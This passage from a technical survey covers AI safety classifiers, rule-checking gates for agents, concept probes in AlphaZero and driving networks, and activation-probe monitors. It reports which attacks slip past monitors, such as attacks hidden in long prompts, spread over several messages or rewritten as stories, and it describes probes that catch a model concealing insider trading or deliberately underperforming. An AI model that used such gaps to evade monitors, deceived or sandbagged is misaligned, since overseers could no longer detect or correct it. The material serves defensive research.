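Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.66 for Llama Guard and WildGuard, and 0.47 or 0.48 for the two pairs that included ShieldGemma. These values imply that Llama Guard and ShieldGemma gave the same verdict on about 86 per cent of answers, mostly because both accepted them. Of the answers that at least one of them flagged, both flagged less than 40 per cent. Even for Llama Guard and WildGuard, the most similar pair, the figure was about 56 per cent.

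Some of this disagreement would remain even if the classifiers made no mistakes. In *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), two people labelled 27,819 items involving images and text, choosing whether a system should allow, warn, review or refuse. They agreed on 85.5 per cent, so a classifier that copied one of them perfectly would still differ from the other on about one item in seven. These percentages are not directly comparable with those in the three-classifier comparison, which used different items and labels.

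Test sets also differ in how strictly they label borderline prompts. The Qwen team scored its largest classifier on two collections of prompts using F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of unsafe texts caught. When the team counted borderline ("controversial") prompts as unsafe, the classifier scored 91.4 out of 100 on a collection called Aegis and 68.8 on one from OpenAI. When it counted them as safe, the scores were 76.0 and 81.3, although the classifier's judgements were the same. An operator therefore can't choose a classifier by its average score without checking whether the test labels match the operator's written policy.

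Some newer guard models take the operator's written policy as input each time they classify a text. *SafePyramid* (2026) tests several, including GPT-OSS-Safeguard. An operator can add a category without retraining the model, but the model's verdict may depend on how the operator words the policy.

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested whether language models that judge records of AI agents' actions change their verdicts when a safety policy is reworded. They rewrote a policy in several ways, and human annotators confirmed that the meaning had not changed. Moving the exceptions to the front had the largest effect on one judge, DeepSeek-V3.2. The share of its verdicts that changed was 9.1 percentage points higher than when the same test was run again. A stronger model, GPT-5.6-sol, showed no such effect, but two runs with identical input still disagreed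 6.3 per cent of the time. Pairs of judges agreed on between 63 and 88 per cent of identical cases.

The judges responded to real changes in the rules. Switching from a strict policy to a lenient one changed 32 to 71 per cent of verdicts, almost always from unsafe to safe. But most of the judges also reacted to features of the policy's wording that should not have mattered.

### From a sentence to a blocked action

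Many language models now work as agents that send email, move money, edit files or control robots. Classifiers built for chat work poorly on agents, which can do harm, such as deleting the wrong folder, without writing anything hateful or explaining how to build a weapon. *HINTBench* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and a Qwen3Guard model on records of complete agent runs, and they detected only 0.25 to 10.5 per cent of the unsafe ones.

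A designer can instead write rules about actions. *LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that translates laboratory safety rules into checks on a robot. One example is a rule about hydrochloric acid: "Do not mix with sodium hypochlorite during operations." Sodium hypochlorite is the active ingredient of bleach, and mixing it with the acid releases toxic chlorine gas.

A language model first translates the sentence into a form with fixed fields. The rule type is chemical incompatibility, the substances are hydrochloric acid and sodium hypochlorite, and the covered actions are pouring, transferring and mixing. The predicate checks whether the destination container already holds an incompatible substance. The severity is high, and the response is to block the action.

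A second program uses the type of rule to select a ready-made check from a library and fills in the substances. When the robot proposes to pour acid into a beaker, the rule applies because pouring is on its list. The check looks up the beaker's contents and blocks the action if it finds sodium hypochlorite. A rule that looked for the word "bleach" in the robot's instructions would miss this if they didn't mention what was already in the beaker.

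Yang and colleagues trained the translator on 812 examples derived from 203 laboratory rules. For rules from sources it had not seen, it reproduced the exact predicate only 23 per cent of the time but was much better at identifying which actions a rule covers. In simulated tasks, unsafe events fell from 39.5 per cent with an untrained translator to 23.8 per cent with the complete system. The robots had monitors in both cases, so the difference measures the value of better translation rather than the value of having a monitor.

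A separate test, with 70 unsafe scenarios and 30 safe ones, shows where the remaining failures come from. The complete system, which translates rules automatically, caught 41 of the unsafe scenarios and missed 29. Rules that people had translated correctly caught 54, so translation errors account for 13 of the misses. The other 16, more than half, got through even with correct translations because the library had no check for the relevant concept, such as whether a reaction is releasing heat.

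Even the correctly translated rules raised false alarms in four of the 30 safe scenarios, compared with seven for the automatic translations.

Some of LabGuard's benefit came from a filter that limits the robot's position, joints and speed, rather than from translated rules. In a pouring task designed to provoke accidents, this filter alone reduced violations from 2.8 to 0.9 per run, and the complete system reduced them to 0.6. All the tests took place in simulation, where the software could look up what each container held. A real robot would have to find this out from labels, records or sensors, and could get it wrong.

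### Which rules can a checker enforce exactly?

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, studies checkers that must decide before each action and cannot undo it afterwards. Such a checker is called a *gate*. Some gates run rules that developers write directly, for example in AgentSpec, a small rule language for agents. Ray's main example is an assistant that handles email and payments under three rules:

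- It must never email personal information to anyone who is not on an approved list.
- It must never transfer more than a fixed amount to any recipient in one day.
- It must send nothing after the user has revoked its access.

A gate can enforce the payment rule exactly by keeping a running total for each recipient and day. If the limit is $500 and the assistant has already sent $300, the gate allows another payment of $200 but blocks one of $250. To enforce the third rule, it only needs a record of whether the user has revoked access. These guarantees depend on the records being right and every action passing through the gate. The payment rule also covers only what is written into it, so the gate will count one person's two accounts as two recipients unless it has a predicate that links them.

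Only part of the email rule can be checked exactly. Comparing an address with an approved list is simple, but deciding whether a message contains personal information requires a judge that reads it. The judge will make mistakes, so the gate will too.

Exact predicates are not always enough to enforce a rule. Suppose a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. The assistant has not broken this rule when it proposes a payment, so a gate that blocks the payment may stop an assistant that was about to send the confirmation. But if the gate allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and the gate cannot reverse the payment. Ray proves that a gate can stop every violation without disturbing any acceptable sequence of actions only when each violation becomes certain at a specific action and the gate has the memory and predicates to recognise that action. A designer could make the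 payment rule enforceable by requiring the confirmation first.

Designers may also want to check a set of rules before using it, for instance to see whether it could ever block anything. Ray shows that a program can always answer this question for a class of rules that includes spending limits, quotas and revoked access. No program can answer it for every set of rules once the rule language allows two counters that go up and down and trigger a rule when they reach zero.

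When rules need a fallible judge, small error rates add up much as they do for probabilistic shields. A judge that independently misses 5 per cent of violations has about a 40 per cent chance of missing at least one of ten violations. Ray tested 23 language models as judges on 132 instructions, 35 of which were attackers' goals. Ray set each judge's threshold using conformal calibration, the method behind the conformal shields for robots, to limit the share of attacks missed. With a limit of 5 per cent, every judge blocked everything. The small sample is enough to explain this, because each calibration set contained only 17 or 18 attacks, too few for the method to certify a miss rate below about one in 19 even for a perfect judge. With a limit of 10 per cent, Gemma-2-9B missed 1 per cent of the attacks but blocked more than three quarters of the legitimate instructions.

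Giving a judge more information can help more than changing its threshold, but the judge must be capable of using that information. Ray made 123 pairs of cases with identical instructions and actions. In each pair, one instruction came from the user and the other from tool output, such as a web page, which has no authority to give orders. A judge given only the action could do no better than chance. When also given the source of the instruction, a model with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised case the higher risk score in 97 per cent of pairs. A model with 3 billion did so in 56 per cent, and one with half a billion did no better than chance.

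Ray also ran an agent with and without a gate, in 949 episodes for each condition. Attacks succeeded in 45 episodes without a gate. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, they succeeded in four, but the gate blocked 78 per cent of the agent's tool calls, and the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 25 to 18 per cent. If each attack needed one call, blocking 78 per cent of calls at random would have stopped about 35 of the 45 attacks, so much of the protection may have come from blocking so many calls. A 7-billion-parameter judge blocked 12 per cent of calls and left task completion almost unchanged, but 30 attacks still succeeded, a reduction that could be due to chance.

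The 3-billion-parameter gate also changed what the agent did next. Ray ran a separate set of 389 tasks with and without the gate, and 34 attacks succeeded only without it, while five succeeded only with it. An agent can respond to a blocked call by trying something else, which may be harmful. Replaying recorded runs, as Terrosi and colleagues did for their car, would show which of the original actions a gate stops, but would miss any attacks that its interventions cause.

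## Do learned systems represent the concepts that safety rules name?

Safety requirements often name things that a network never outputs. *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance of Deep Neural Networks* (Schwalbe, 2022) gives the example "eyes usually belong to an obstacle". A typical object detector has only a few labels, such as "pedestrian", and none for eyes. To check whether the detector respects this rule, an engineer must therefore look for a counterpart of "eye" inside the network.

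Researchers test in three ways whether a learned system represents a concept that a safety rule names. They change one feature of a scene and watch what the system does, they try to decode the concept from the network's activations, or they alter the activations and see whether the behaviour changes. The last test gives the strongest evidence, because a network can hold information that it never uses.

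### Changing one feature: the agent that ignored the coin

In the classic behavioural test, described in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and during training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, still dodging enemies and obstacles competently.

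Running right and fetching the coin had earned the same reward throughout training, so the rewards gave the agent no reason to prefer the coin. The coin had also always been next to a wall, so the agent might have learned to run to the wall instead. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall passable. The agent reached it 114 times and ran straight through every time.

Measuring only how often the agent collected the coin would have hidden the problem. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the coin in 59 per cent of test levels, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.5 per cent because the coin often lies on the way. The small difference may only mean that the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

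More varied training largely fixes this failure. In the original experiment, placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the failure and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere in the level. But a designer has to know which feature to vary. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, and nobody could have predicted from its training score whether it would follow colour or shape.

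### Decoding human concepts from AlphaZero

A behavioural test shows what a system responds to, but not what its network represents. Chess is useful for studying representation because people have named and formalised many of its concepts. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games, so any human concepts in its network did not come from imitating people.

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) searched the network for more than 100 such concepts. Some were simple, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen. The most complex was the overall score that Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, gives a position.

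For each concept, McGrath and colleagues trained probes on positions from human games. Each probe computes a weighted sum of a layer's 16,384 activations, and the training method pushed most of the weights to zero. They kept the probes this simple because a more powerful one might compute the concept itself instead of decoding it from the network. As controls, they trained the same kind of probe to decode concepts from the raw board position and to predict random numbers. The first control tests whether the network makes a concept easier to decode than it already is from the board. The second tests whether a probe can fit even random numbers, in which case its accuracy is little evidence that the network represents the concept.

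They measured how well a probe predicts a graded concept with

$$r^2 = 1-\frac{\sum (c-\hat c)^2}{\sum (c-\bar c)^2}$$

where c is the concept's true value in a position, ĉ is the probe's prediction and c̄ is the average value. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0.

Probes predicted Stockfish's overall score with an r² above 0.75 from the tenth of the network's 20 layers, once AlphaZero had trained for 64,000 of its million steps. Early in training, r² was very low. Probes could also accurately detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, although nobody had trained the network to report this. So AlphaZero's network came to hold information about many human concepts without human examples.

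The probes decoded other concepts poorly, especially those about pawns, and scored near zero on a few at every layer. The network may still represent these concepts, because a probe with few non-zero weights will struggle with a concept spread over many squares. Some concepts, including the material balance, were easiest to decode in early layers and then faded, so searching only the last layer would have missed them.

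Among the largest errors were 12 positions where the probe's estimate of Stockfish's score was far too favourable to White. In all 12, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish looks further ahead when pieces are being exchanged, so its scoring formula can ignore a capture that is about to happen, while AlphaZero's network has to anticipate some captures itself. Both programs have a concept of a good position, but they evaluate some positions differently for a reason that a chess player can understand.

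### From decodable to used

McGrath and colleagues point out that a probe cannot distinguish a concept from something else that usually accompanies it, so the network may not represent the concept that the probe appears to decode. Changing the chess position does not always separate the two. For example, if a queen is shielding its king, moving the queen out of danger exposes the king to check, which changes both the queen's safety and the king's.

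A probe's accuracy can also have little to do with the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns that a sufficiently flexible probe can reach high accuracy by exploiting noise. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a check for a related error. Researchers give words random labels, and if the probe learns those too, it may just be memorising words. The same paper describes how Elazar and colleagues tested whether a language model uses the decoded information, by removing the decoded direction from the model's activations and measuring how much its performance changed.

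*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) applied this idea to a probe that reads from a language model's activations whether a statement is true. It split the activations into separate features and ranked them twice, by how closely they matched the probe and by how sensitive the model's behaviour was to them. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12 per cent, and the probe's accuracy alone would not have shown which features affected the model's behaviour. Removing features that ranked highly in both flipped up to 27 per cent of the model's outputs, compared with 6 per cent for the same number of features that matched only the probe closely and 1 per cent for random ones.

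The opposite error is also possible. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied networks that count the objects in an image. In the final layers, a probe could read the count from the activations at the objects' positions, but changing those activations did not affect the answer. Changing the activations at the same positions in the middle layers did affect the answer, even though the count was hard to decode there, so an engineer who relied on decoding would have monitored the wrong layers.

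Interventions on AlphaZero suggest that it does use some human concepts. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, took puzzles grouped by strategic theme, with 100 positions for each theme, and found a direction v in the activations for each one. They then shifted the activations z towards v:

$$\tilde z=(1-\alpha)\,z+\alpha\beta\,\frac{\lVert z\rVert}{\lVert v\rVert}\,v$$

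Here α sets how far to move and β scales the added direction to the size of the activations. Amplifying a theme in this way helped AlphaZero solve more of that theme's puzzles. The gain was largest for the directions that had best identified their concept in held-out positions. This suggests that those directions affect AlphaZero's choice of move.

A concept can also influence behaviour in some situations and not in others. Langosco and colleagues had trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right-hand corner of a maze, and *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined the network of a similar agent. Several groups of its activations tracked the cheese. Replacing them with activations from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere sent the agent to that other place, but only if it was close to where the cheese had been in training. An engineer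 who tested the agent only near the usual location would find that it uses the concept "cheese", and might wrongly assume that it does so everywhere.

Interventions can push a network into a state that no real input would produce, and its behaviour may then change because the network has broken down. To help rule this out, *Decodability is Not Causality* tested random changes of the same size and checked that the output still made sense.

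### Concepts that chess players lacked

Schut and colleagues also searched AlphaZero for concepts that people did not have. They compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with lines it had considered and rejected, then looked for a direction in its activations that scored higher along the chosen line at every step. To focus on difficult ideas, they used positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero chose different moves.

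Schut and colleagues discarded 97.6 per cent of the resulting directions because examples of them could not teach an earlier version of the network to play more like the final one. They then discarded 27.1 per cent of the rest because activations from human games could describe those directions about as well as activations from AlphaZero's own games could.

Four grandmasters, who hold the highest title in chess, tried to learn some of the remaining concepts. Each first attempted puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

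| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Each test had only 12 to 16 puzzles per player. Together the four players went from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52. Chance alone would rarely produce such a large rise, but there was no comparison group. The players might have picked up AlphaZero's general style instead of the particular concepts, or the second set of puzzles might have been easier. One player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before studying and then missed the move in a later puzzle on the same concept.

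One of the learnable concepts included a bishop move that invites the opponent to chase the bishop away with a pawn. The bishop then retreats to the square where most players would have put it in the first place, as the grandmaster did. The detour seems to waste a move, but the advanced pawn weakens the opponent's king, which in one line makes a queen sacrifice worthwhile several moves later.

Schut and colleagues found that such ideas often combine familiar concepts in ways that break the usual rules of thumb. For instance, AlphaZero might prioritize space on the board over the safety of its own king. Someone who writes rules for a system by listing human concepts could therefore include both "space" and "king safety" and still be unable to predict which one the system will prioritize.

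### A network that looks for runways

Aviation regulators have begun to ask about a network's internal concepts. In its guidance, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency expects developers to monitor a learned system's internal picture of the situation as well as its inputs and outputs. Valentin, Beyer Bruvik and colleagues (2026) tried to supply evidence about that internal picture in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*. They studied a network that locates the four corners of a runway in an image taken during the approach. A landing system could use the corners to calculate the aircraft's position.

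The network divides each image into 256 patches and represents each patch by 384 numbers. Valentin and colleagues separated these numbers into features that might be easier to understand, as Ahmed and colleagues did with their robot policy. They found 512 features, and a combination of at most eight of them reproduced more than 90 per cent of the variation in the patches they tested.

Valentin and colleagues sorted the features by how evenly they were active across the four image sources: a flight simulator and three services that supply satellite or aerial views. A feature that responds to runways should be active about equally often in all four, while one that responds to the simulator's textures should not be. For each feature, they divided the standard deviation of the four activation rates by their mean. A feature active in 2 per cent of patches from every source scores 0, and one active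 in 8 per cent of patches from one source and in none from the others scores about 1.7. They labelled the lower-scoring half of the features "content" and the other half "style".

They then estimated how much the network's output relies on each feature, based on the feature's weight in the final calculation and how often and how strongly it is active. Content features accounted for 82 per cent of the total. The image patches that activated them most showed threshold markings (the stripes at the start of a runway), the edges of the tarmac and the horizon. Style features responded to rendering faults and background textures.

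The match is encouraging, because an engineer might well choose to monitor runway markings and edges. But Valentin and colleagues did not specify in advance which features a good landing network should have, and it is easier to recognise a sensible feature afterwards than to predict it. They also selected some of the examples they show. Their sorting method would label a feature that responds to clear skies as content if all four sources showed clear skies.

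The 82 per cent also does not establish that the network uses these features in the stronger sense. Valentin and colleagues did not remove any of them to see whether the estimated corners moved. The final calculation compares patches, so a feature equally active in all of them would cancel out but could still have a high reliance score. A second network, which was not pretrained on other images, had a similar share of 80 per cent but a median error of 3.2 pixels instead of 1.9, so the share did not distinguish the better network from the worse one.

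### What driving models rely on

Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026) make a much stronger claim about driving models in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*. They write that these models often rely on statistical patterns in their training data instead of the basic traffic facts that govern safety. The two studies they cite both tested research models in the CARLA simulator.

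*Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023) is the older study. Many end-to-end driving models receive their route as map points in the centre of the lane, about 30 metres apart. A model given these points completed 84 per cent of its route on average, while a version given only commands such as "turn right" completed 56 per cent. To find out why, Jaeger and colleagues forced the car out of its lane. The planned path bent towards the nearest map point, which usually brought the car back. But if the next point was beyond a bend, the model could head straight for it and cut across the oncoming lane.

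The network had information about the bend. One of the models also produces a map of the road as a side task, and the map was quite accurate even though the planned path did not match it. Jaeger and colleagues suspected that the cause was a component that averages activations over the whole scene and so discards positions. When they replaced it with one that keeps positions, the share of the route completed rose to 93 per cent, and collisions with fixed objects fell from 1.04 to 0.55 per kilometre. This is good evidence that the concept was decodable but little used until the new design gave the planner access to it.

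Jaeger and colleagues built these changes into a new model, TransFuser++. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tested it and six other learned models on pairs of routes. Each pair consists of a route and an altered version with the same location and traffic but one difference, such as the kind of obstacle. On average, the models' success rate was 22.8 per cent lower on the altered routes. The table gives some of the worst results, using a score out of 100 that combines completed routes with driving quality.

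| Change to the scene | Model | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roadworks without the main warning sign | TransFuser++ | 33 | 0 |
| Roadworks without the main warning sign | SimLingo | 76 | 56 |
| Roadworks without traffic cones | PlanT 2.0 | 100 | 0 |
| Pedestrians walking along the lane | SimLingo | 99 | 20 |
| A wall across the road, usually with a picture of a road on it | four best models | about 100 | 0 |

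PlanT 2.0 receives the exact positions of objects from the simulator, so perception errors cannot explain its failure. It apparently learned to change lanes for cones, and it stayed in its lane when only the large warning sign blocked the way. It also swerved around a mailbox that was outside its path but stood where a cone might. On a completely blocked road, TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle ahead but still planned to drive at full speed.

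Other concepts carried over much better. When the change affected something the car should slow down or stop for, the four best models lost only 7.2 per cent of their score on average. Three of the four handled stop signs with altered textures, such as snow or stickers. Results for animals were mixed, with two models more likely to react correctly to deer and zebras, whose upright legs look somewhat human, than to pigs and crocodiles. This looks like a shifted boundary, in which "pedestrian" covers some animals because of their shape.

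The two studies therefore support a narrower claim than the one they are cited for. The models rely on incidental cues for some tasks, especially steering round obstacles and handling situations that call for unfamiliar behaviour, but respond to more general features when deciding whether to slow down. The most dramatic results may also come from very few routes, since *Fail2Drive* spreads 100 pairs over 17 kinds of scenario. Gerstenecker and colleagues limit their conclusions to simulation. Neither study tested a commercial system such as Waymo's, which has far more data and may rely on different cues.

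A rule-based driver lost less than 2 per cent of its score on the altered routes. This is weak evidence for rules in general, because the driver had perfect information about the scene and Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended it to handle the new scenarios.

### When test categories do not match the policy's

When a policy doesn't use a concept that a safety rule names, this matters most to the people who plan tests. Suppose a car's policy responds to the warning sign at roadworks and not to the blocked lane. The company tests the car on 1,000 simulated roadworks, all with a sign, and the car avoids the obstacle in 990, so the company records a failure rate of 1 per cent for "roadworks". If 2 per cent of real roadworks have no sign and the car fails at all of them, its true failure rate is about 3 per cent, and two thirds of those failures are of a kind that the company never sampled.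 Testing another 100,000 roadworks with signs would give a more precise failure rate for roadworks with signs, but it would still miss the failures at roadworks without them.

The same problem affects the checker's test results. Suppose that in the tested failures the car had already slowed to 5 m/s for the sign before misjudging the gap. At a braking rate of 4 m/s², it needs about 3 metres to stop. A checker that detects the obstacle and brakes 20 metres away prevents all of these crashes, so its measured coverage is 100 per cent. Without a sign, the car arrives at 15 m/s and needs about 28 metres to stop. The checker still brakes at 20 metres, but the car hits the obstacle at about 8 m/s. Its coverage on the road is about 33 per cent, even though its rule names the right danger and its sensors measure it correctly.

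Recording coverage by type of danger, which helps when a policy changes, does not solve this problem. "Roadworks" was on the list, but it contained two groups of situations that the policy treats differently. Engineers can find such splits by testing matched pairs, as Gerstenecker and colleagues did, if they guess which features of the scene to vary. Features decoded from the network may suggest candidates. If one is active whenever a warning sign is in view, an engineer could remove the sign from the scene and see whether the car still changes lanes.

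### Rules about outcomes

A rule about outcomes, like the RSS following-distance rule, can stop a dangerous action whatever cue led the policy to it. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues built a guard that checks each command from a trained driving model and replaces any that breaks a rule with the nearest permitted command. The guard's main rule, that the car must not drive into anything solid on its planned path, is about an outcome.

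The guard draws a corridor around the model's planned path and checks it for obstacles using the model's object detections and radar. Radar detects solid objects without classifying them, so it can detect a crocodile or a pile of debris that the model has no label for. The guard then calculates an RSS-style stopping distance and limits the throttle or applies the brakes.

Patiño Idarraga and colleagues ran a later version of TransFuser on the *Fail2Drive* routes with and without the guard. With the guard, the success rate rose by 15 per cent and safety-critical collisions fell by up to 53 per cent, without retraining. Explicit rules can thus prevent many failures that come from unused concepts, though nearly half of the safety-critical collisions remained even in the best case.

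This may be partly because the guard still relies on the model for some concepts. It needs the model's planned path to decide which obstacles matter, and its rule for red lights depends on how the model interprets the scene. If the planned path bends around an obstacle, the guard narrows its corridor to avoid blocking a sensible manoeuvre, even though the model may be swerving for a bad reason. An outcome rule also tends to act late, when the car is already approaching at speed, so it needs sensors that see far enough ahead.

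## Do monitors that read a model's internal activations close the gap?

A network computes its activations before it produces an output, so a monitor that reads them might give earlier warning than a rule about outcomes. It might also detect something that isn't visible in the output, such as a chatbot internally representing its own answer as false. Most such monitors are probes, which Google and Anthropic now use to screen chatbot traffic because they cost almost nothing to run. But people still choose what each probe should detect.

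### How a probe works as a monitor

The simplest probe takes the activations h from one layer, multiplies each by a learned weight, adds up the results and adds a constant b. A function σ then turns the total into a score between 0 and 1:

$$p=\sigma(w\cdot h+b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose a layer has only two activations, h = (2, −1), and the probe has weights w = (1.5, −0.5) and bias b = −2. The total is 3 + 0.5 − 2 = 1.5, which gives a score of about 0.82. Real layers have thousands of activations, but the calculation is the same.

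To find w and b, engineers collect examples and label each one y = 1 if it contains the concept and y = 0 if it does not. They run the examples through the network, record the activations, and adjust w and b to make the average of this penalty as small as possible:

$$-\,y\log p-(1-y)\log(1-p)$$

A score of 0.82 gets a penalty of 0.20 if the label is 1 and 1.70 if the label is 0, so confident mistakes get the largest penalties. The network itself doesn't change during this training.

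The engineers then choose a threshold, and the monitor raises an alarm whenever the score exceeds it. The score in the example would trigger an alarm at a threshold of 0.8 but not at 0.9. A language model has separate activations for every token, so the engineers must also decide how to combine a text's token scores, for instance by taking their average or maximum.

Reading activations takes very little computation because the model has already calculated them. Cunningham and colleagues, who built the probe in Anthropic's current classifier system, estimate that a probe on all 46 layers of a mid-sized model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate text classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 20,000 times as many.

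### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose one exchange in 10,000 is dangerous, and a monitor detects 90 per cent of the dangerous exchanges and raises a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. In a million exchanges, it catches 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only about 8 per cent of its roughly 1,090 alarms are therefore real.

In general, if π is the share of dangerous cases, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

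$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}$$

Better detection hardly changes this. Even if a monitor caught every dangerous exchange, only 9 per cent of its alarms would be real. To make half of the alarms real, the engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.009 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate was that low, they would have to test the monitor on about 33,000 harmless examples without a single false alarm.

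Whether it is good enough for 8 per cent of alarms to be correct depends on what an alarm does. If an alarm blocks the answer, 1,000 people lose a harmless answer for every 90 dangerous ones stopped. If it sends the exchange to a slower and better checker, that checker has to examine only about one exchange in 900.

Many studies of probes report the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1. Even at an AUROC of 0.91, if only one case in 10,000 is dangerous, about 900 harmless cases will on average score higher than the dangerous one.

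### Probes that look for dangerous requests

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations that could lead to serious harm, such as someone asking a chatbot for medical advice. The probes used activations from one layer of Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-4o wrote the training examples, and the tests used six other datasets, most of them written by people.

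The probes had an average AUROC above 0.91, similar to that of text monitors built from language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The probes needed about a millionth of the computation, provided the activations were already available. But at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the best probe caught 43 per cent of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55 per cent for the best language model.

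Half of the test conversations were high-stakes, so at that threshold about 98 per cent of the probe's alarms would be real. That share would fall to about 30 per cent if one conversation in 100 were high-stakes. McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend probes as a first filter. They also found that a probe and a text monitor together often did better than either alone, which suggests that the two make different mistakes.

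Google's probes have the narrower task of detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compares several probe designs with Google's language models, which were prompted to classify the text of the same requests. The table shows error rates in per cent for a plain linear probe that averages its token scores, the improved probe the team selected, and Gemini 2.5 Flash as a text classifier.

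| Test | Plain probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms: ordinary coding requests | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| False alarms: harmless security questions | 11.4 | 6.7 | 14.1 |
| False alarms: very long harmless prompts | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Missed: short attack requests | 13.7 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Missed: attack requests in very long prompts | 99.1 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| Missed: attacks spread over several messages | 63.3 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
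| Missed: attacks rewritten as stories | 47.6 | 42.5 | 20.7 |
| Weighted error over all tests | 6.2 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

The weighted error counts false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro (2.2) did slightly better on this measure than the selected probe, which cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. The comparison somewhat favours the probe because Kramár and colleagues trained it for the task and tuned its threshold, while the language models only had instructions.

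The plain probe missed almost every attack in very long prompts because it averaged scores across all tokens. Suppose a harmful request takes up 200 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt. If each of those tokens scores +5 and every other token scores −1, the average is −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. Using the highest single token score avoids this problem but causes false alarms, because one mistaken high score among hundreds of thousands of tokens is enough to flag a harmless prompt. One probe that used maximums missed none of these attacks but flagged 44 per cent of the long harmless prompts. The selected probe averages scores over ten-token windows and uses the highest average.

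The plain probe failed because it misread a concept, not because of which concepts the model represents. It caught 86 per cent of short attack requests, but an arithmetical choice by its designers made it miss the same kind of request in a longer text.

If one request in 10,000 is dangerous and the selected probe has a false-alarm rate of 0.7 per cent, only about 1 per cent of its alarms would be real. Kramár and colleagues therefore also tested a cascade, in which the probe classifies the clear cases and passes uncertain ones to a language model. When the probe passed about 8 per cent of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer weighted errors than either alone, although the margins of error are wide. Google has since added probes for cyberattack requests to its Gemini products.

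Anthropic's results allow a fairer comparison, because Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe and two text classifiers for the same task. They tested them on about 7,000 recorded exchanges in which people tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They set each classifier's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1 per cent of a collection of ordinary chats. The probe let through fewer successful attacks than the smaller text classifier and nearly matched the larger one, which Anthropic built from Claude Haiku 4.5. However, the probe was more likely to flag harmless scientific questions.

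The probe and the larger text classifier together did much better than either alone, and better than the two text classifiers together. The probe's scores also correlated less with the text classifiers' scores than the two text classifiers' scores did with each other. All three classifiers learned from the same set of exchanges, so this is good evidence that activations add useful information in practice. The system now in use therefore uses the probe both to screen traffic and to help judge the exchanges it passes on, where its score counts for 55 per cent of the final decision.

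### Probes that look for deception

Dangerous requests are visible in the text, so a good enough text classifier can find them without reading activations. Deception is a harder test, because a lie and an honest mistake can use the same words. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained a probe to tell the two apart.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how the probe is trained. The model receives an instruction to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, followed by the start of a factual statement, such as "The blue whale is the...". The probe learns to tell from the activations which instruction the model received. The training leaves out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe can't learn whether the statement is true instead. The probe had an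 AUROC above 0.96 on tests that included a model concealing insider trading and a model deliberately underperforming.

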